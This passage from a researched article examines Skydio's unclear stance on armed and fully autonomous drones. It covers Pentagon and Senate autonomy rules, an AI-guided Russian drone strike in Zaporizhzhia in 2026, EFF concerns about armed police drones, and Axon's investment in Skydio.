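DroneXL noted that Skydio had not publicly said whether the 2020 principles still applied. It does not appear to have done so since.

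## 2026: rules on autonomous weapons and armed police drones

Bry wants elected governments, rather than drone companies, to limit what armed drones may do. How reassuring this is depends on the limits governments set. It also leaves the status of one of Skydio's promises unclear. DroneXL noted that Bry walked back the promise about putting weapons on Skydio's drones but did not directly repudiate the other half of the clause, in which the company said it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons.

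### From following a car to choosing a target

A drone attack involves at least four tasks: flying to the area, keeping an object in view, choosing which object to hit, and deciding whether to attack. Software can do some of these while people do the rest. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the last two.

Skydio's software can fly the drone and keep a subject in view. Bry told The Verge that it could not yet follow a fleeing car between tall buildings as well as the best police pilots, but that it would in the future. In that example a person has already picked the car, and none of Skydio's known functions chooses what to attack.

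Following a car is still close to what many attack drones in Ukraine do. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes "last mile" guidance, in which a remote pilot selects the target and software steers the drone through the final stage of the attack. This software and Skydio's tracking both keep a moving camera on an object that a person chose, but the attack drone then flies into the object, while Skydio's keeps its distance. Skydio could therefore help build a last-mile weapon without contradicting its stated opposition to fully autonomous weapons, although doing so would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to arm its own drones.

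Opposing a kind of weapon takes more than not selling it. A company could lobby for a ban, testify in favor of one or sign a public statement, as Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers did in 2022 about arming general-purpose robots. Bry testified to a House aviation subcommittee in April 2021, but the hearing was about aerospace innovation and was not an obvious place to raise the subject. He had a better opportunity in his 2024 testimony on combat in Ukraine but did not use it. He also did not ask lawmakers to restrict such weapons when he predicted to Axios that robots alone would never fight wars, or when he answered Patel in June 2026. None of these statements fulfills the promise.

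### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It covers a soldier who approves every shot, but arguably also a commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an area without civilians and lets it choose which ones to attack.

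The directive does not ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires that the department test the weapons and that people be able to intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials who review new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

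The Pentagon has sometimes made the policy sound stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop," and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. People usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. Holding a commander responsible afterward also does not mean that the commander chose the target.

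*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a debate in which the participants cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A U.S. Senate bill defines it as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This definition includes weapons that a person supervises and could stop. Skydio promised to oppose "fully" autonomous weapons but did not define "fully," so it could say that its promise does not cover supervised weapons, even though the Senate bill would count them as autonomous.

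On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the policy's first fixed schedule for revision. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of hurrying. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version put weapons in the field faster, shortened their testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, so the rules in force by December may differ from the 2023 text.

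In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would define what human judgment requires in using autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but for other weapons the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomy and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon office that would test these weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

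In October, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects that, according to officials, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that same month, and by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

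All this makes it harder for Skydio to both rely on the military's judgment and keep its promise, because the Pentagon's policy allows the weapons that Skydio said it would oppose. In 2026 the directive was up for revision and senators were drafting their own version, so it was a good year for the company to argue for a stricter rule.

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. The meetings work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Their latest mandate was to agree on the elements of a possible international instrument in time for a treaty review conference in 2026. Those elements would bind only governments that joined an agreement based on them.

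### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men died. Ukrainian commanders and investigators told Kramer that no pilot was guiding the drone. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, and once it was close, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks.

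The investigators thought so because the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. The drones contained a Jetson Orin module, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code that determined which objects it would attack. The code is the most important evidence. A drone with no antenna could be flying to preset coordinates, but DroneXL points out that it would not need a Jetson for that.

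This evidence has limits. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the *New York Times* article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia and who have an interest in how the world sees Russia's weapons.

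Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But it may not have been the first attack of its kind. A month before the strike, a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry described a test two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarizes that account, which appeared in *New Scientist*.

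Whether the Molniya was a fully autonomous lethal weapon depends on what counts as the target. People chose to attack the gas station, but the software chose to strike a propane tank there. The Ukrainian test is a clearer case of full autonomy because the people running it chose only an area. A company that promises to oppose fully autonomous weapons needs to say which of these it means, and Skydio has not defined the term.

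Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia. It told the *Times* that the module is a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups, and that resellers offer it widely. After Ukraine found one in a Russian cruise missile, the company said it cannot track its products after selling them but will act if a customer violates export controls, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. DroneXL counted four families of Russian weapons that have carried the module.

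This supports Bry's point that bad actors ignore a supplier's terms. No Skydio policy would have saved anyone at the gas station, and Russia had little reason to want an X10, which Bry said costs about $15,000 without the cloud software or the advanced sensors. But Nvidia sold a general-purpose computer, and someone else wrote the software that turned it into part of a weapon. If a supplier refuses to write targeting software, the buyer must make it or find it elsewhere. Russia managed to do that, so a refusal may only cause delay.

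Skydio also has more control over its products than Nvidia has over a loose circuit board, because it sells complete aircraft and writes the software that flies them. Its customers include the US Army, which would probably obey its terms. Skydio could therefore affect American weapons by declining to develop target selection, at least if the Army wanted Skydio to build them. Restraining Russian weapons would require an agreement that Russia accepted, or some way to penalize Russia for using them.

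### Who decides whether police may arm drones

The EFF responded to Bry's June interview by asking what it meant for police. It argued that "the internal ethical commitments of companies" now matter more than laws in determining whether American police arm their drones. Skydio supplies entire fleets for Drone as First Responder programs, which send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. The EFF feared that armed military drones could lead to armed police drones, because police have adopted military equipment before, such as surveillance balloons.

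EFF thought Bry was signaling that Skydio would not restrict what any of its customers do. This goes further than his words, since he was answering a question about the military. EFF may also understate the role of the law. The rule Bry cited to Shawn Ryan is probably a 2018 federal law against operating drones with dangerous weapons. But that law lets the Federal Aviation Administration authorize exceptions, so it would not necessarily stop a police department with federal support from flying armed drones.

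In 2022 San Francisco became the first city to change its policy on robots to ban police from using deadly force with them. EFF considers this a start but wants rules that explicitly cover both drones and robots and prohibit all bodily harm, including harm from Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. It also wants cities not to buy armed machines.

The distinction between deadly and lesser force matters because the next armed drones in American cities may well not be meant to kill. EFF reported that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in fall 2026. The drones would distract a gunman, crash into him or shoot an irritant at him. San Francisco's ban on deadly force would not cover a drone armed only with pepper spray. It is unclear whether Skydio's promise about "weapons" would cover one, because the company did not define that word either.

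Bry responds to worries about police drones by pointing to local oversight, which he described to The Verge. He argued that council approval of contracts gives the police and the company a reason to satisfy residents, and that even the harshest critics are useful because they hold the company to account. Skydio's public flight record, the Transparency Dashboard, lists the reason for each flight but leaves out the video. Skydio began showing what ground the camera covered after a woman worried that police had filmed her on her own property. Bry said they had not, and the new feature would let her check.

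Patel asked who would check the dashboard, since the company that sells the drones also provides it. Bry said there was no perfect answer, and that sheriffs and police chiefs have to explain themselves to the public when something goes wrong. He did not name an independent body. The department also decides what to share. In its current privacy principles, Skydio says that police customers "can" publish their flights, which does not oblige them to.

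DroneXL's editor, Haye Kesteloo, saw another weakness when he watched the police department's Skydio drones at New York's "No Kings" protests. They hovered over the crowds for hours, landing only to change batteries, whereas Bry had compared his drones to a flying body camera that responds to a particular emergency. A public flight record could document this kind of surveillance, but Kesteloo pointed out that it would not prevent it.

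Weapons would test this system in ways that cameras have not. A council that approves a camera drone may not have considered whether police may later attach a weapon to it, and a map of the drone's flights would not show what it was carrying. Councils can ban weapons in the purchase contract or pass an ordinance before they buy. Either would suit both EFF, which wants lawmakers to act, and Bry, who says that communities should decide. They disagree about what should happen where nobody has voted. By Bry's reasoning about the military, the company would leave the choice to its customer, in this case the police department. EFF doesn't want the public to depend on either the company or the police.

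### Axon's investment

These questions became more pressing in November 2026, when Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio. The deal valued Skydio at $5.2 billion before the investment. Axon received a minority stake without voting rights and became the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety customers in the United States and Canada. Page reported that the two companies had considered a full acquisition but decided against it. Skydio remains independent and keeps control of its defense business.

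Axon has tried to arm drones before. In June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, it announced plans for a drone with a Taser that could stop a gunman in a school. Most members of its AI ethics board resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. EFF attributes the pause to a national backlash. The board could only advise Axon, so the outcome depended on how much Axon cared about the criticism. EFF objects to this kind of reliance on a company's conscience, although the pressure worked in this case.

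The terms of the investment that Page reported concern ownership and distribution. Axon has an ordinary commercial reason for the deal, since it already sells equipment to police and more departments are buying drones. Bry was joking when he suggested that Ryan talk to Axon about a weapon. The investment is therefore not evidence of a plan for armed police drones.

Without voting rights, Axon cannot use its shares to make Skydio accept a weapon. But the deal puts Axon between Skydio and every police department that buys a Skydio drone in the two countries, so a department that wanted a Taser on one would naturally ask Axon, which would have to decide whether to refuse. If Axon fitted the weapon itself, Skydio could say that it had not put a weapon on its drones, much as it can say about the Army's grenades. Such an arrangement would be harder to reconcile with Bry's 2020 statement that Skydio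 would not work with companies that intended to put weapons on drones. Axon could settle the matter by forbidding its customers to arm the drones, as Motorola Solutions already does in its contracts.
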